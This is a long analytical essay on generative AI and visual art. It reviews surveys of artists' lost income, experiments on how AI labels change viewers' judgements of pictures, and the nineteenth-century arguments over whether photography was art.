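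W. P. Carey School of Business' *Post-ChatGPT* (2026) quotes Makridis as saying that artists who adopted generative AI earned slightly more, with considerable statistical uncertainty. Makridis calls the results "somewhat positive" but cautions that they come from the technology's early days. More recent figures from Adobe show American job postings for creative professionals rising by 8 per cent between September 2025 and April 2026. Adobe has an interest in good news, however, and not every posting leads to a hire. Staff postings could also rise while freelancers lose commissions, if employers give one designer with an AI tool the work they would have given to five outside illustrators.

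### What artists say they have lost

Surveys reach freelancers whom wage statistics often miss, but respondents have to judge how much of a loss is due to AI. An illustrator whose client has stopped calling may not know whether the client now uses an image generator, has found somebody cheaper or has run out of money.

bne IntelliNews' *Japanese artist earnings drop as generative AI rises* (2026) describes the largest survey, in which the Freelance League of Japan questioned 24,991 people in creative work, more than half of them illustrators, in October 2025. About 12 per cent said that generative AI had reduced their income over the previous year; 9.3 per cent reported losing between 10 and 50 per cent of their income, and 2.7 per cent reported losing more than half. Some described clients who expected faster work for less money because they assumed the artist would use AI.

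A smaller Japanese survey found more losses. The newspaper Nikkei and the Freelance Association asked about 300 visual creators in March and April 2026, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Impact*. Of these, 22 per cent said AI had reduced their income, 9 per cent said it had increased their income, and 49 per cent reported no change. About one in five of those who lost income had lost at least half their sales. The most common explanation was that companies were using AI instead of ordering work, and one illustrator mentioned generic icons and simple designs. The two surveys recruited their samples separately, and one sample is about 80 times larger, so the difference in results doesn't establish that conditions got worse over the winter.

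In Britain, the Association of Photographers reports much higher numbers. In January 2026, 58 per cent of the members who responded said they had lost commissioned work to generative AI. Videomaker notes that the share was the same a year earlier, but the average reported loss had risen from about £14,400 to £34,900. The association's press release, *Brave New World?* (2026), says income is "down by 142%", which is impossible, because 142 per cent is the increase in the average reported loss.

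PetaPixel mentions that the same respondents reported a 10 per cent rise in income. These answers could both be true. A photographer whose income rose from £50,000 to £55,000 might believe that she would have earned £90,000 without AI. She would then report a £35,000 loss, which is an estimate of work she never had, despite earning £5,000 more than the year before. A few very successful photographers could also have raised the average while most members earned less. Members licensed 65 per cent fewer commissioned images, which suggests a real change in the work, though AI alone did not necessarily cause it.

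PetaPixel also gives a total loss of £1,012 million, apparently for the association's members, which can't be right because there are only 3,000 of them. That is the total if 58 per cent of Britain's roughly 50,000 professional photographers each lost £34,900. Members who had lost work had more reason to answer the survey, so extending their losses to the whole profession is hard to justify.

British illustrators report losses less often than photographers do. CEPIC's *The Silent Collapse*, published by an association of picture agencies, cites a Society of Authors survey in which 26 per cent of illustrators had lost work to AI by early 2024 and 37 per cent reported reduced income. The higher figure for income would make sense if some illustrators kept their clients but accepted lower fees. 1854 Photography's *It is time for image-makers to get organised to protect themselves* puts the share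 who have lost work at 32 per cent. Internationally, The Daily Cartoonist's *State of Illustration 2025* reports a survey of 1,500 illustrators in which incomes were growing more slowly, though this could have happened without AI.

Creators' fears about AI far exceed the losses they report. In the large Japanese survey, 88.6 per cent regarded AI as a threat to their livelihood, over seven times as many as had lost income to it. Almost half of the creators in the Nikkei survey expected their income to fall within three years. They may be right, especially as the tools have improved quickly, but their fears should not count as evidence of losses that have already happened. Nor should forecasts such as CEPIC's, which puts the potential annual loss in stock photography at 232 to 698 million dollars. CEPIC reached that range by assuming that AI would replace 5 to 15 per cent of demand.

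### What lower pay could do to the pictures

Some effects on what people make have already been measured. There are fewer human-made stock images, and they have shifted towards niches. On Pixiv, even unpaid uploads by established illustrators fell by about a tenth relative to those of comic artists. In the Nikkei survey, 6 per cent of creators had decided to stop creative work or were considering closing their business. The remaining steps between lower pay and different pictures are inferred, because no study here follows artists' incomes and their work together.

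Time is the most likely link. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), based on interviews with 30 Bangladeshi freelancers, concludes that when workers and clients use the same tools, the faster working time becomes the basis for the price. Suppose an illustrator charges 400 dollars for a picture that takes her two days. If clients learn that AI can cut this to half a day and offer 100 dollars, she keeps her daily rate only if she works at the new speed and finds four times as many clients. The fee no longer covers a second day spent trying a stranger composition. In an experiment by Jo and Raghavan, people kept more of the AI's text when they had to meet a standard than when they had to be original, which suggests that such work would also become more alike.

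Pictures that cost a lot to make could become rarer. A stock photographer may have to travel, hire models and wait for the right weather, and her costs don't fall when she loses sales to generated pictures. Goldberg and Lam calculate that on a subscription of 30 dollars for ten images, the seller earns about one dollar a month for each image a customer uses. At that rate, a modest loss of sales could make a trip to photograph a remote fishing village unprofitable. An AI seller could still offer a convincing picture of a fishing village, but it would not be a record of a real one.

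Routine work may also matter more than its artistic interest suggests, because icons, simple advertisements and stock photographs can support an artist while she makes something more personal. Miniature painters lost much of this kind of dependable trade to photography. If today's illustrators lose theirs, some will take other jobs and draw in the evenings, with the freedom to draw what they like but less time to do it. Others may concentrate on clients who specifically want human work. In the Nikkei survey, 24 per cent of the creators had met clients who asked them to prove that they had not used AI.

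## How do people judge pictures they believe were made by AI?

People usually rate a picture lower when they learn that AI made it, yet many prefer AI pictures to human ones when the pictures are unlabelled. They are also poor at telling the two apart, at least with paintings. People who argue about whether the public dislikes AI art often confuse these findings. A client who asks an illustrator to prove she drew something by hand may have no complaint about how it looks.

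### Can people tell the difference?

The largest test with artworks took place on the blog Astral Codex Ten in autumn 2024. Its author posted 50 pictures, 24 by human artists and 26 made with AI, and asked readers to say which were which. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed the answers of 11,123 people. The median respondent got 60 per cent right; guessing would give about 50 per cent. The AI pictures were better than the average AI picture because they came from people who make AI art and the organiser had removed any with garbled text or malformed hands.

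Huang, Shen and Gan (2026), in *Judging AI-generated paintings*, used more closely matched pictures. They showed 356 people six paintings by artists such as Frans Hals and Grant Wood, each beside an AI version with a similar subject, composition and style. People picked out the AI version 54.9 per cent of the time. In two of the six pairs, most people (60 and 67 per cent) said that the real painting was the AI one. Random guessing would not produce majorities like these, so people must have shared some mistaken idea of what AI pictures look like. Detection did not simply improve with more art education. Of three groups with different backgrounds, only the people with some art education clearly beat chance.

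Results for photographs vary much more. In Pavão's *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), 165 people tried to tell real photographs from Midjourney images and were right 54 per cent of the time. But the 1,664 people in Kim and Kim's *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) averaged 85 per cent with faces. Much of the gap probably comes from the choice of pictures, since Pavão deliberately collected difficult ones. Accuracy also depends on the generator. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports accuracy of 80 per cent for portraits made by ChatGPT and 89 per cent for those made by Google's Imagen 3.

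When people are unsure whether a human or an AI made a picture, they tend to answer "human". The table shows this for several studies, including *Interpretation of AI-Generated vs. Human-Made Images* (2025), *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) and Razak's *Distinguishing Human from Machine* (2026), which tested only 33 high school art students.

| Test | Pictures | Human-made ones recognised | AI ones recognised |
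|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Art | 63% | 58% |
| Razak | Art | 70% | 50% |
| *Interpretation of AI-Generated vs. Human-Made Images* | Portraits, landscapes, objects, everyday scenes | 78% | 61% |
| *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* | Everyday scenes | 80% | 58% |
| Same study | Special scenes | 79% | 40% |
| Kim and Kim | Portraits | 86% | 85% |

Even with this tendency, people would falsely accuse many artists. Suppose that 10 of every 100 pictures on a site come from AI, and that visitors recognise 61 per cent of AI pictures and 78 per cent of human-made ones. They would catch about 6 of the 10 AI pictures but wrongly accuse the makers of about 20 of the other 90, so roughly three-quarters of their accusations would be false. Artists therefore have good reason to record their process in case somebody accuses them of using AI.

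People can get better at recognising AI images with practice. In *Bridging the Gap*, participants recognised 42 per cent of them at first and 56 per cent after seeing some examples. But image generators improve too. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Where does the bias begin?*, tested 200 paintings from Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image and tied participants' pay to their accuracy. For most of the paintings, people did not clearly do better than guessing. Each painting had only about 60 judges, though, so one that 60 per cent of people spotted could still have been classed as undetectable.

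### Do people like AI pictures when nobody labels them?

In *Human perception of art in the age of artificial intelligence*, Van Hees, Grootswagers and colleagues (2025) showed people pairs of artworks, one by a human and one by DALL-E 2, and found that they preferred the AI works. A separate group could tell the two apart better than chance, so the AI works did not have to be indistinguishable from human ones to be preferred. Grassini and Koivisto (2024), in *Understanding how personality traits, experiences, and attitudes shape negative bias*, found a similar preference among people who could not tell AI works from human ones. In the blog test, AI pictures made up 55.6 per cent of people's favourites and 52.2 per cent of the other pictures they judged.

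These results don't show that AI makes better pictures than people do. When a researcher compares 20 AI images with 20 human ones, choosing different human works could reverse the result. The blog test also included AI pictures chosen by people who know how to get good ones.

People tend to assume that humans made the pictures they like. Respondents to the blog test believed that their own favourite was human-made 77 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for other respondents judging the same pictures. After Chen and colleagues adjusted for how often each person answered "human" and how human each picture looked to everyone, being a person's favourite still raised the chance that they judged a picture human-made by 22 percentage points. The increase was almost the same for AI and human-made favourites.

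Even among the people who disliked AI art most, 47 per cent chose an AI picture as their favourite, and 80 per cent of those who did thought a human had made it.

This pattern has at least two explanations. People may enjoy a picture more because they think a human made it, or they may take their enjoyment as evidence of a human maker. Chen and colleagues looked for clues in an earlier experiment in which 230 people rated ten poems, judging each poem's quality before saying who had written it. Each extra point on a seven-point quality scale went with an 11.5-point higher chance of answering "human". Because the ratings came first, this seems to favour the second explanation. But participants knew from the start that the study was about authorship, so they may already have suspected an AI while reading.

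### What does a label change?

Researchers test the effect of an AI label by showing people the same or closely comparable pictures, marked as human-made or AI-made. de Rooij (2025) combined such experiments in a meta-analysis, *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art*, and found that an AI label moderately lowered judgements of meaning, such as how profound or creative a work seemed. The label slightly lowered emotional responses, such as liking and sense of beauty, and judgements of basic visual qualities like colour, although the result for visual qualities rests on only six studies.

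The label effect varied widely between studies. It was stronger among older people, and stronger online than in laboratories and galleries. Older people in Kim and Kim's portrait test were also worse at spotting AI. Among participants who used a phone, accuracy fell by 0.6 percentage points per year of age. If the same holds for art, older people may be less likely to notice AI images even though they mind them more.

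The experiments in the meta-analysis date from 2017 to September 2024, and many presented AI as an independent artist. Dolan (2026) reports in *Bias against AI art is so deep* that de Rooij worries this framing may provoke a stronger reaction than real artistic practice would, since artists normally use AI as a material or tool. A label such as "painted by AI" leaves out the person who wrote the prompts and chose the result.

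Wang and colleagues' first experiment gives a more recent estimate. They showed 40 paintings in pairs to 65 people, whose average age was 24, and labelled one painting in each pair as human-made and the other as AI-generated. AI had made all the paintings, and they swapped the labels for half the participants. On a seven-point scale, the same paintings scored 5.29 for liking with a human label and 4.87 with an AI label. The 0.42-point gap is noticeable but modest, and seeing the two labels side by side may have enlarged it.

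In *Will people embrace AI art?* (2026), Zhang, Huang and colleagues found a similar effect among 60 Chinese students who did not study art. They report an effect size of 0.73 for liking, which matches a formula meant for two separate groups. But the same students rated pictures under both labels, and the usual formula for that design gives 0.51.

The label effect also exists in writing. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals (2025) had 556 people compare passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau with versions by the language model GPT-4. Labels shifted their choices by 13.7 percentage points in favour of supposedly human work. The shift was 34.3 points among AI models that judged the same passages, perhaps because they had learned the bias in training.

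### Why does it matter who made a picture?

Researchers have proposed that viewers feel the lack of the effort, intention or authenticity they expect from a human artist, that AI threatens their belief in human uniqueness, or that they have moral objections to it. Most experiments change more than one of these factors at once.

A viewer who wonders why a figure stands alone in the snow may assume that a human painter had a reason, but stop looking for one if the painter was a program. Wang and colleagues tested whether the label effect depends on such reflection. In their second experiment, 126 students looked at labelled paintings. Half of them saw each painting for 0.5 seconds while remembering a four-digit number. The others had at least five seconds and were told to think about the painting's meaning. The AI label lowered liking by 0.11 points in the first group and by 0.45 in the second.

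This suggests that the bias comes more from thinking about a picture than from instantly disliking it. Scientific American's *People who know more about AI art find it less ethical*, by the researcher Ionela Bara, similarly reports that people showed no strong automatic preference for human or AI art in a rapid sorting task. But Wang and colleagues asked the reflective group to consider each painting's "intended creative meaning". That instruction may have drawn attention to the lack of an artist who intended something, so people who are only given more time might react less strongly.

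In their third experiment, Wang and colleagues gave some of the 127 participants a text of about 30 words on each painting's visual features and possible meanings. The text never mentioned a maker and was the same under both labels. It reduced the label effect from 0.40 to 0.12 points. GPT-4 had drafted the texts, so an AI's interpretation helped people enjoy pictures they thought had no human author. The results fit the idea that viewers need help finding meaning in work they believe AI made, but the researchers did not measure whether anyone perceived an intention.

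**Effort.** Zhang and colleagues told 60 students about SuperPainter, a fictional AI that had cost 500 million yuan to develop and took 30 to 40 minutes over each picture. Students thought it put in more effort than an ordinary AI but less than a human. They also rated its supposed paintings as more creative, beautiful and refined than the ordinary AI's, though they did not like them significantly more. Perceived effort may explain the higher ratings, but students may also have expected an expensive new model to produce better pictures. *Humans versus AI* (Bellaiche, Shahi and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier research in which videos of robots physically producing art reduced the bias. Those videos showed a maker with a body as well as effort, so either may have reduced it.

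**Authenticity.** A perfect forgery can take as much work as the original, and its maker has intentions too, but it lacks the connection to a particular artist that many buyers want. An AI picture may disappoint for the same reason. None of these experiments isolates authenticity. An experiment could do so by asking viewers to compare a picture that someone spent 40 hours making with an AI generator and one that she drew herself in ten minutes. If viewers mainly value effort, they should prefer the first. A preference for the second would suggest that they value the artist's own hand in the work.

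**Threat to human distinctiveness.** If people think only humans can make art, a machine that makes it may threaten their view of themselves. *Defending humankind* (Millet, Buehler and colleagues, 2023) reports four experiments with 1,708 people in which the same artwork seemed less creative and inspired less awe when it was labelled as AI-made. Chen and colleagues note that this effect was strongest among people who see creativity as uniquely human.

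Zhang and colleagues tried to create a sense of threat. They asked 120 students to choose between pictures labelled as the work of a company's artists and pictures labelled as AI-made. Some students read that the company wanted AI to help its artists, and others read that it wanted AI to replace them. Those who read about replacement chose the AI pictures much less often. However, they also read that the company might cut jobs if the AI did well. They may therefore have chosen the artists' pictures to protect jobs, which is closer to a moral objection than to a feeling that human uniqueness is under threat.

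**Moral objection.** Bara's experiments separate ethics from taste more clearly. In the first, 100 people saw AI pictures in the style of the Spanish painter Joaquín Sorolla, and half of them also read how a generator learns from a large collection of art. Those who read the explanation found the pictures just as attractive but less morally acceptable, especially when someone made money or won acclaim from them. So people can object to how a picture was made without finding it uglier, and moral objection alone is unlikely to explain why an AI label affects how beautiful people find a picture. However, the explanation did not dwell on consent or lost jobs, and a blunter one might have affected taste too.

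A general distrust of AI doesn't explain the label effect well either. Zhang and colleagues asked 102 students to judge ideas for using new materials, such as making belts from a flexible resin. Labels didn't significantly affect how novel or useful the ideas seemed. People may care less about the author when they are judging whether something works. But this experiment used short texts instead of paintings, so the change of medium could also explain the result.

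Intention has the best experimental support so far, because the label effect grew when people reflected on meaning and shrank when they had help doing so. Effort probably contributes, but it is hard to separate from expectations of quality.

### Two disputes

In April 2023 the German artist Boris Eldagsen refused a prize at the Sony World Photography Awards. His black-and-white portrait of two women had won a category of the open competition, and he revealed that he had made it with an image generator. He argued that AI images and photographs should not compete for the same award. The case shows that someone can admire a picture and still think it doesn't belong in a photography competition. It is weak evidence that the picture fooled the jury, because the organisers said he had told them about AI's role before they announced the result.

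May (2026) reports in *Everyone in this AI art row has a point* that a Belfast gallery divided creative professionals that year by deciding to show AI-generated art. Eldagsen objected to putting AI images in the wrong category, which a separate prize would have resolved, but a separate room would not satisfy people who think a gallery should not show AI art at all.

Public opinion also depends on what people are asked to accept. Bara mentions a survey in which many Americans were comfortable with AI as a tool for creative professionals but not as a replacement for them. Respondents to the blog test rated AI art "on an artistic level" from 1 to 5. Of those who answered, 42 per cent were positive and 33 per cent negative. Readers who volunteer for a test on AI art do not represent the public. The question also left out jobs and copyright, so someone who gave AI art a 5 could still want galleries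 to refuse it.

### Does dislike stop people from buying?

AI pictures sell despite people's dislike of them. In early 2025 the auction house Christie's held a sale of AI art in New York. Bara reports that it raised more than $700,000 and beat its estimates, although over 6,000 artists protested. However, auction results are weak evidence of general taste, because two keen bidders are enough to push up the price of a lot.

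The stock-image marketplace is better evidence, since its AI images were labelled and many customers still bought them. A company that needs a picture of a tennis ball for a web page has little reason to care what the photographer felt. Its choice is more like judging useful ideas, where labels made no clear difference, than like looking at a painting. People who object to AI art on a wall may still buy an AI picture for a newsletter.

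Participants in an experiment can also mark down an AI picture without having to pay more for one made by a person or wait a week for it. A better test would offer people the same picture under different labels and let them spend their own money on it.

### Does AI make human work more valuable?

Comparison with AI pictures could make people think more highly of human ones. Horton, White and Iyengar (2023), in *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity*, found that people judged works labelled as human-made to be more creative when they saw them alongside works labelled as AI-made. They ran their first two experiments in 2017 and 2018, before most people had used an image generator, and their last in 2023. The contrast may be less striking now that AI pictures are common.

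When people rate pictures labelled as human work above those labelled as AI work, the gap alone doesn't show whether the human label raised ratings or the AI label lowered them. In Wang and colleagues' second experiment, the reflective group rated paintings labelled as human work 0.15 points lower than the hurried group did, and those labelled as AI work 0.48 points lower. Reflection therefore mostly lowered ratings of the supposedly AI paintings and didn't raise ratings of the supposedly human ones. The stock-image market can't show whether buyers would pay more for human work, because every picture there costs the same.

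People may respond better to pictures that show signs of being made by hand. The designer Debbie Millman argues in *The Art of Mess in the AI Era* (2026) that smudges, abandoned lines and other traces of work are becoming part of what makes art valuable. She cites a 2015 study in which people found handmade objects more attractive, partly because they felt that the objects contained the maker's love. That study predates image generators and was not specifically about pictures, so it is better evidence that people like handmade things in general than that AI has made them value handwork more.

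Visible traces of the artist's hand may not keep their value for long, because AI can imitate them. Millman expects generators to produce false thumbprints and stray bristles, which would make a picture's documented history more important than its surface. For an artist who works digitally, sketches and recordings of the process may be the only evidence of handwork she can sell.

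## What did critics and defenders say about early photography?

Most people who wrote about photography in 1839 welcomed it. The famous attacks came in the late 1850s, when portraits had become a large business and photographers were asking to be recognized as artists alongside painters. Critics thought the camera was good at recording facts, and some feared the public would mistake that for art, but they rarely predicted that it would destroy art. Photographers did not have a secure place in art museums until about 1940, and the argument that won them that place contradicted one they had relied on for decades.

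### A picture nobody had to draw

The daguerreotype, the first widely used photographic process, made one unrepeatable image on a silver-coated copper plate. *Eighteen Thirty-Nine* (Newhall, 1990) translates the broadside in which its inventor, Louis Daguerre, announced the process. Daguerre promised that people could take detailed views in a few minutes "without any notion of drawing", and said the process was not an instrument for drawing nature but a way for nature to reproduce herself. In London, The Spectator ran a notice on 2 February 1839 headed *Self-Operating Processes of Fine Art*.

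The French government proposed to buy Daguerre's process with pensions and give it to the public. Daguerre's *History and Practice of Photogenic Drawing* (1839) reprints the speeches made for the bill. The interior minister told the deputies that a patent would be useless because anyone who knew the secret could use it, and the least skilful person would then draw as exactly as the best artist. The astronomer and deputy François Arago said that copying the hieroglyphics on Egyptian monuments by hand would take legions of artists many years, but one man with a daguerreotype apparatus could do it.

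In 1839, promoters of photography advertised that nature makes the picture and nobody needs to know how to draw. Twenty years later, these claims were the critics' main premise for doubting that photographers deserved to be called artists, so later defenders had to argue against them.

### "From today, painting is dead"

In the best-known story about the arrival of photography, the French history painter Paul Delaroche sees a daguerreotype and exclaims, "From today, painting is dead!" No known source from his lifetime records the remark. Bann (2001), in *Photographie et reproduction gravée*, traces it to a popular book on photography that Gaston Tissandier published in 1874, 35 years after the supposed event and 18 years after Delaroche's death. In Tissandier's version, Delaroche snatches a plate from Daguerre's hands and shows it to everyone. The historian Helmut Gernsheim repeated the story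 in 1955 and added that Delaroche had spoken "hysterically".

Evidence from 1839 suggests the opposite. In January the physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot reported that he had seen Daguerre's pictures with Delaroche, who admired them and thought they could teach artists a great deal about how light falls. That summer Arago asked Delaroche for a written opinion to support the bill, and Delaroche called the invention "an immense service" to art. He was struck that the minute detail did not spoil the broad masses or the general effect, and he expected painters to use the process to build collections of studies quickly. He was recommending photography as an aid to painters, a more modest claim than that photographs are art.

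Farkas, in *Mostantól a festészet halott*, objects that missing sources don't prove Delaroche never said painting was dead. That is fair, and Delaroche may have left any doubts out of an opinion written to help a bill through parliament. But if he did say it, he contradicted what he had said in January and again in the summer, and nobody wrote the remark down for a generation. Farkas also mentions that Tissandier himself did not believe painting had died, and that he went on to say the art of Raphael and Michelangelo was still alive.

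By the 1870s the idea was a cliché. Photo Museum Ireland's *1839* finds echoes of it in Gustave Flaubert's *Dictionary of Accepted Ideas*, a satirical list of things people say without thinking. Tissandier may have attached a common saying to a famous name. The line is still useful for publicity, and the Barnes Foundation used it to title a 2019 exhibition, *From Today, Painting Is Dead*, while admitting that the story sounds far-fetched.

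### Gallows for the engravers

The best-documented fears about lost work in 1839 concerned engravers. Most of the public knew famous paintings only from prints, and the most admired prints came from copper plates that an engraver had cut by hand, a slow process. According to Bann, the engraver Bervic needed seven years for one plate, and an engraving of Delaroche's *Execution of Lady Jane Grey* appeared some 25 years after its engraver began it. In his note, Delaroche assured engravers that they had nothing to fear, since they would make the copies of Daguerre's pictures. Arago left that passage out of his speech and told the deputies only that Delaroche had answered those who worried about "our able engravers".

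Théodore Maurisset joked about the worry in his lithograph *La Daguerréotypomanie*. It appeared in the satirical journal *La Caricature* on 8 December 1839, according to MFAH's *La Daguerreotypomanie*. In the print, crowds queue to have their portraits made, men hang from gallows to the right of centre, salesmen offer equipment and lessons, and a balloon carries a giant camera in place of a basket.

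Maurisset's sign offers the gallows for hire to "MM. les graveurs", the engravers, and the J. Paul Getty Museum's *La Daguerreotypomanie* correctly identifies the hanged men as engravers. But later descriptions often treat them as artists in general. The foreword to Lowry and Lowry's *The Silver Canvas* (1998) describes artists committing suicide, and the Library of Congress description reproduced in Luminous-Lint's *La Daguerréotypomanie* interprets the hangings as the death of art.

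An ordinary daguerreotype was a poor substitute for an engraving because nobody could print copies from it. Maurisset probably chose engravers anyway because of Alfred Donné, a physician who was trying to etch daguerreotype plates so that a printer could ink them like an engraver's plate. *La Daguerreotypomanie*, a commentary on a photogravure site, notes that a second sign in the lithograph refers to Donné and advertises daguerreotype proofs on paper. If Donné had succeeded on a commercial scale, the engravers would have had a direct competitor.

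Delaroche's reassurance held up for about twenty years. Publishers hired engravers to copy daguerreotypes of Athens and Egypt for travel books, and fine engraving was still thriving in the 1850s. But by then photographers could print on paper. In 1858 and 1859, a photograph of Delaroche's *Marie-Antoinette* sold in Britain for 12 shillings, while the engraving cost 40. The photographer, Robert Bingham, had photographed the engraving instead of the painting, so the cheaper print depended on the work of the engraver it undercut. Hand engraving of this kind eventually disappeared.

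### Eastlake gives the camera its own work

The British critic Elizabeth Eastlake knew photographers well. She had posed for the early photographers Hill and Adamson in Edinburgh, and her husband, the painter Charles Eastlake, was the first president of the Photographic Society in London. In her essay *Photography*, published in the *Quarterly Review* in April 1857, she set out to decide "how far the sun may be considered an artist" (quoted in On This Date in Photography's *June 1*, 2019).

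Much of her case against the camera is technical. The plates of the 1850s reacted quickly to blue and violet but slowly to red and yellow, so a deep blue came out pale and a golden yellow came out dark. Grass also came out very dark. Bright spots spread, so the point of light in an eye could look like a cataract. Clouds needed a shorter exposure than the land, so the photographer got either a black landscape or an empty white sky. The camera did best with near, rough surfaces such as carved stone and rusted armour.

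Eastlake thought portrait photographs had become worse as they became sharper. A painter takes most care over the most important part, she argued, but a photograph showed every button and flounce while leaving the face comparatively unfinished. She had seen a likeness to Rembrandt in the tiny, blotchy paper portraits of the 1840s that she no longer saw in the detailed ones of 1857. She therefore sided with Sir William Newton, a miniature painter who had scandalised the Photographic Society by suggesting that slightly out-of-focus pictures could be more beautiful.

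This argument was about photography as it then existed, and Eastlake expected no great improvement apart from colour. Most of the faults she listed were out of date within fifty years. In 1873 the German chemist Hermann Vogel discovered that dyes could make plates sensitive to green, and by the early twentieth century photographers could buy plates that recorded the whole visible spectrum.

Improvements in chemistry could not answer Eastlake's other argument. She held that art begins after accurate drawing, when an artist selects, rejects and joins his own mind to what he sees. In her view, this takes free will, which a machine lacks. Her argument assumes that the photographer contributes too little will of his own to matter, a premise she barely defended. Her own essay gives some reason to doubt it, since she credits the pictures in photographic exhibitions partly to the photographers' taste.

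Eastlake valued photography as a record of facts. She thought that few people wanted art, but that everyone now wanted facts, cheaply and quickly. To her, photographs of the moon, the seabed, a ship's launch or a prize ox belonged to a new form of communication that was "neither letter, message, nor picture". Even a clumsy photograph of a child preserved the actual shoes and the favourite toy, which a painter would hardly bother to record. The Metropolitan Museum of Art's *Lady Elizabeth Eastlake* says that her essay positions photography among the fine arts, but she gave it an honoured place outside them. She was also optimistic about its effect on the painting trade, expecting the camera to spare good painters their drudgery and rid the world of bad ones.

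### Baudelaire blames the public

In 1859 the Société française de photographie exhibited in the same Paris building as the Salon, the official art exhibition, though visitors had to use a separate entrance. The poet Charles Baudelaire reviewed that year's Salon for the *Revue française* and titled one chapter "The Modern Public and Photography". According to *Baudelaire et la photographie*, this is his only prose text on photography.

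According to Baudelaire, the public reasons that photography is art because art is the exact reproduction of nature and photography guarantees exactness. He rejects the first premise and thinks people are fools to believe the second. He writes that a vengeful god answered the crowd's prayers and sent Daguerre as its messiah, and that society rushed like Narcissus to admire its own trivial image on metal.

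Baudelaire also feared that painters would give in to the public's bad taste. Artists and the public influence each other, so a public trained on photographs would reward painters for painting what they saw instead of what they dreamed. If photography were allowed to replace art in some of its functions, he thought, it would soon supplant or corrupt art altogether, with the help of the crowd's stupidity. He offered little evidence beyond the pictures he disliked at the Salon, but his argument implies a real prediction that painting would become more literal and less imaginative as photographs spread.

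He also called the photographic industry a refuge for failed painters who were too untalented or too lazy to complete their studies. This is a weak argument about trade. Several leading French photographers had trained as painters, but someone who fails at painting may still be good at photography. French critics had complained about commerce in art before photographers exhibited anywhere near the Salon. *Photography and other menaces to nineteenth century French literary and artistic traditions* cites Louis Peisse, who wrote in 1844 that the Salon was turning into a bazaar. Some of the hostility to photographers therefore came from an older objection to commerce in art.

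Baudelaire accepted photography as a very humble servant of the sciences and arts. It could fill travellers' albums, help naturalists and astronomers, and preserve a record of crumbling ruins and manuscripts. He compared it with printing and shorthand, which had neither created literature nor replaced it. Eastlake would have accepted nearly all of this, but they disagreed about whether photography would stay in that role. She thought it would because a machine could not make art, while he thought the public would treat photographs as art anyway.

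Baudelaire did not dislike every photograph. He was friends with the photographer Nadar and sat for him several times. In 1865 he told his mother that he wanted a portrait of her that was exact but had the softness of a drawing. This was close to what Newton had recommended to the Photographic Society.

### What photographers said they contributed

Photographers could answer complaints about exactness by saying that they knew how to leave things out. Gustave Le Gray, who had studied painting under Delaroche, wrote in 1852 that the beauty of a photograph nearly always came from sacrificing certain details. He often worked with paper negatives, whose fibres softened the image. For some of his seascapes, he printed the sky from one negative and the water from another, which also avoided the exposure problem that Eastlake would later describe.

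Nadar thought the art of photography lay in the encounter with the sitter. In an 1857 lawsuit against his brother over the use of his professional name, he argued that anyone could learn the theory of photography in an hour and the basic practice in a day, but that nobody could be taught a feeling for light or the quick understanding of a person that produces a true likeness instead of an indifferent one. He accepted Daguerre's boast that the process was easy, but denied that this settled whether photography was an art.

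Louis Figuier, a popular science writer, argued in his review of the 1859 exhibition that the lens was an instrument like the pencil or the brush, and that feeling made the artist, whatever the process. *Baudelaire et la photographie* names him as photography's only defender at that Salon. His argument depends on a photographer's choices of subject, viewpoint, light, pose and print making a visible difference. If they do, two photographers with the same equipment should produce recognisably different pictures of the same face. Nadar's customers evidently thought it mattered whose studio they visited.

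Some British photographers tried to prove that photography could be art by constructing pictures from several negatives. Oscar Rejlander combined about thirty in *The Two Ways of Life* (1857), an allegory of virtue and vice arranged like a Renaissance fresco. Henry Peach Robinson used five for *Fading Away* (1858), which shows a dying girl and her family. Robinson later wrote a manual, *Pictorial Effect in Photography* (1869), with chapters on balance, contrast and unity. He took most of its illustrations from copies of familiar pictures, and hoped the book would help in "elevating an art in which I have a profound faith".

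These photographs proved that a photographer could plan a picture. But Robinson conceded a good deal by asking people to admire a photograph for following the rules of painting. A viewer could call the composition of *Fading Away* conventional, just as they might a painting's, without learning anything about what a camera was good for.

Official opinion was divided. In 1862 a French court accepted that photographs could be works of art for copyright purposes. The same year, the organisers of London's International Exhibition proposed to show photographs with the machinery, and gave them a separate section only after photographers protested.

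### Societies, exhibitions and a slow change of status

Photographers in Britain were not at first free to use the main process for making photographs on paper, because William Henry Fox Talbot held a patent on it. *A Manual Of Photography* prints the 1852 letters in which Lord Rosse and Charles Eastlake, the presidents of the Royal Society and the Royal Academy, asked him to relax the patent for the good of art and science. Talbot gave up most of his rights but kept control of portraits taken for profit. The Photographic Society was founded in 1853 and its French counterpart in 1854.

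Regular exhibitions gave photographers an audience, though the profession was not very large. Davanne's *Rapport sur la XIe exposition de la société Française de photographie* counts 85 exhibitors with the French society in 1869, 110 in 1870, 96 in 1874 and 130 in 1876. Davanne concentrated in the 1876 report on photography's great practical uses because the public usually saw it completely differently. As a spokesman for photographers, he was still presenting it as a useful servant seventeen years after Baudelaire's review.

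*La technique et son récit* (Gunthert, 2003) argues that photography's cultural recognition depended on its history being written early, and that Figuier's popular accounts of scientific inventions played an important part in this. Readers learned to see photography as one of the century's great discoveries. This made it respectable as an invention, like the steam engine, rather than as an art.

### The Kodak and the flood of amateurs

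Until the 1880s, even a dull photograph was evidence of some skill with plates and chemicals. In 1888 the American manufacturer George Eastman began selling the Kodak, a box camera that cost 25 dollars and came loaded with film for 100 pictures. The owner posted the camera back to the factory, which charged 10 dollars to develop the film, make the prints and reload the camera. Eastman's slogan was "You press the button, we do the rest." In 1900 he introduced the Brownie, which cost one dollar.

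Millions of people could now make pictures without skill, as Daguerre had promised, and this embarrassed photographers with artistic ambitions. The American photographer Alfred Stieglitz complained in 1899 that a "fatal facility" had brought photography into disrepute as a way of making pictures. He and his allies had to answer the question critics had asked in the 1850s, how a photograph differed from a painting, and also explain how their own photographs differed from everyone else's.

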